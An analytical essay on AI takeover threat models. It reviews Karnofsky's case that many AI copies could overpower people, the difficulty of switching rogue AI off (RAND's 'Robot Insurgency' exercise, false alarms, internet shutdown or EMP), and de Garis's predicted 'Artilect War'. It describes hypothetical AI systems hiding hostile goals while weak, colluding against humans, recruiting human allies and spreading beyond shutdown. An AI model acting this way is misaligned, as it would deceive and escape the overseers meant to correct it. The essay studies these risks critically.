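Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has funded research on AI risk, argued in 2022 that people would probably lose. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he sets aside whether AI would attack and asks what would happen if AI systems worked together to overthrow humanity. He thinks AI with roughly human abilities would be dangerous enough because there could be so much of it, whereas other writers had imagined a superintelligence that invents unstoppable weapons.

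Karnofsky's estimate depends on developers needing far more computing power to train a model than to run it. If training takes as much computing as running one copy for 300 million years, the same computers can afterwards run 300 million copies for one year. Using another researcher's figures for a human-level system built around 2036, Karnofsky calculates that its developer could run several hundred million copies, more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces and roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. He compares them to a huge, skilled population on another planet that could reach Earth only through the internet, and thinks people would be right to fear an attack from it.

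The exact number of copies is uncertain. Karnofsky says that a later date would make it larger, so an earlier one should make it smaller, unless models have also become cheaper to run. Even several hundred million copies could not repair an electrical transformer or hold a bridge without hands, so at first they would need people or robots to act for them.

Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit human allies, some with promises of good treatment later. The Spanish conquest of Mexico makes this plausible. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with only a few hundred soldiers, but when he took the Aztec capital two years later, most of his army were Indigenous allies who wanted to be rid of Aztec rule. Many of them saw the Spaniards as useful partners in an older quarrel. A government losing a war might similarly accept help from AI against its human enemy.

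Karnofsky's weakest assumption is that AI systems would take the same side. Companies and governments will own many rival systems, and some of these might warn people about the others or help to stop them. He replies that a balance of power would not help if AI systems had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate against them. That is true, but it assumes they would cooperate, which is the point in dispute. Copies of one model may well share a goal, but models from different companies might have as much reason to distrust each other as to distrust people.

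He also expects hostile AI systems to behave well for most of the time they are weak. Rebels usually wait to attack a government until enough others will join them, then start fighting quickly. It would make sense for a hostile AI to wait until it could keep its own power stations and factories running. If it did, its dependence on people would only postpone the conflict, and years of good behaviour would be poor evidence that it was safe.

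But waiting is also risky for AI. Developers often replace their models, so a system that waited could be replaced by one with different goals. People might also discover its goals. A system that acted hastily or on bad information could therefore attack too soon and fail, which would warn people of the danger. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents, but doubts they would make the whole world stop using AI.

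### Switching AI off

Anyone who says "we would just switch it off" is predicting that people would notice the danger in time, agree on what to do, and accept the consequences. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models within days, but it knew which models it wanted withdrawn and the company obeyed. A hostile system might be harder to isolate. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so stopping one that had spread might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

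*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise that tested how people might respond to an attack by AI. Participants played the American president's senior security advisers. They first faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had spread through the world's computer networks and were damaging economies and armed forces.

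Participants in the exercise wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI. A government that wrongly blamed China might retaliate against a country whose help it needed. Many participants also thought that existing capabilities were inadequate and that stopping AI agents that had spread so far might be nearly impossible. The scenario assumed this spread, so their opinion is not evidence that AI agents could spread that far. Each run lasted only two hours and required no preparation, so the exercise is better evidence that experienced people lacked a ready plan than that real officials would fail to make one.

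Even a good warning system would produce many false alarms if real takeovers were rare. Suppose that one serious cyberattack in 1,000 is the start of an AI takeover, and that investigators recognise 99% of these but also mistake 1% of ordinary attacks for takeovers. Among 100,000 attacks, they would identify 99 takeovers and raise 999 false alarms, so about ten alarms in eleven would be false. Shutting down much of the internet each time might still be worthwhile if a real takeover would be permanent, but a government that had already done so twice in response to false alarms would struggle to do it again.

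Countries would also have to act together. If AI ran a country's payments and air defences, its leaders would want rival countries to switch off their AI first. This is the same collective action problem that makes it hard to stop building AI, but countries would have much less time to solve it.

The last-resort options have serious drawbacks. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: shutting down the global internet, exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and using specialised AI against the rogue system. The first two would also cut people off from hospitals, payments and each other, and the third would require them to trust another AI.

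A country could switch AI off with much less disruption if it had prepared to manage without it for a month. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted secure communications, backup systems for essential services, and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. But companies and governments save money by not keeping the old systems and staff, so without a deliberate effort, switching AI off is likely to become more disruptive as AI takes over more work.

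### A war between people

People might fight each other before they fought AI. In *The Artilect War* (2008), Hugo de Garis predicted that the question of whether to build "artilects", machines with trillions of trillions of times human mental capacity, would dominate politics and cause a war late this century. He was doing similar work himself at the time, building an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China.

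Hugo de Garis expected people to split into three camps over artilects, his term for machines far more intelligent than humans. Cosmists want to build artilects and regard it almost as a religious duty. Terrans, named after the Earth, oppose building them because artilects might decide to exterminate people. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some Cyborgs hope this would avoid a conflict between the other two camps, but de Garis expected Terrans to see them as no better than Cosmists.

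According to de Garis, the Terrans would have to strike first. Once artilects existed, it would be too late to defeat them, so the Terrans would prefer to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. The Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves. This is an extreme case of Goldstein's point that a side that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight now.

More recent writers apply the same reasoning to countries. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A war between states seems more likely than one between philosophical movements, because states already have armies. But a first strike need not lead to a general war. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and the two countries did not go to war over it, though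 Iraq continued its programme in secret.

De Garis predicted billions of deaths by extending a graph of past wars. Its three points are 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. If deaths kept growing at the average rate between the first and last points, a major war in 2090 would kill about 8 billion people. But a line through only the two world wars would give nearly 140 billion deaths, far more people than will be alive. Three points are too few to establish a trend, especially when de Garis chose them because they were large. He left out China's Taiping Rebellion, which killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s with much simpler weapons than those of 1914.

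Deaths as a share of the population show no such rise. *The Puzzle of War*, a forum post, estimates that the share of the world's people who died in conflicts each year fell by about 47% per century between 1400 and 2000. But the date explained only about 8% of the variation, so this trend is a poor guide to the next war too. Nuclear weapons could already kill a great many people, so a war with billions of deaths is possible, but the graph does not show that one is likely.

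De Garis's evidence for two firm camps is even weaker. He used to end his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe people out. The vote usually split between 60–40 and 40–60, and he took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. But people who attend a talk on artilects are not typical of the public, and he offered them only yes or no. He also admitted that most people, himself included, were "highly ambivalent", so a close vote does not show that the two sides would be prepared to kill each other.

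When the Quinnipiac poll offered Americans more choices, the largest group wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it or speed it up. De Garis predicted attacks on the heads of AI companies, and the petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home fits that prediction, but a single attack is much less than a war.

De Garis also expected the American and Chinese defence ministries to support building artilects, because neither could risk letting the other get ahead. If so, the Terrans would have to fight the world's strongest armies. He imagined that the Terrans would first seize control of a world government, which he thought would probably exist by mid-century.
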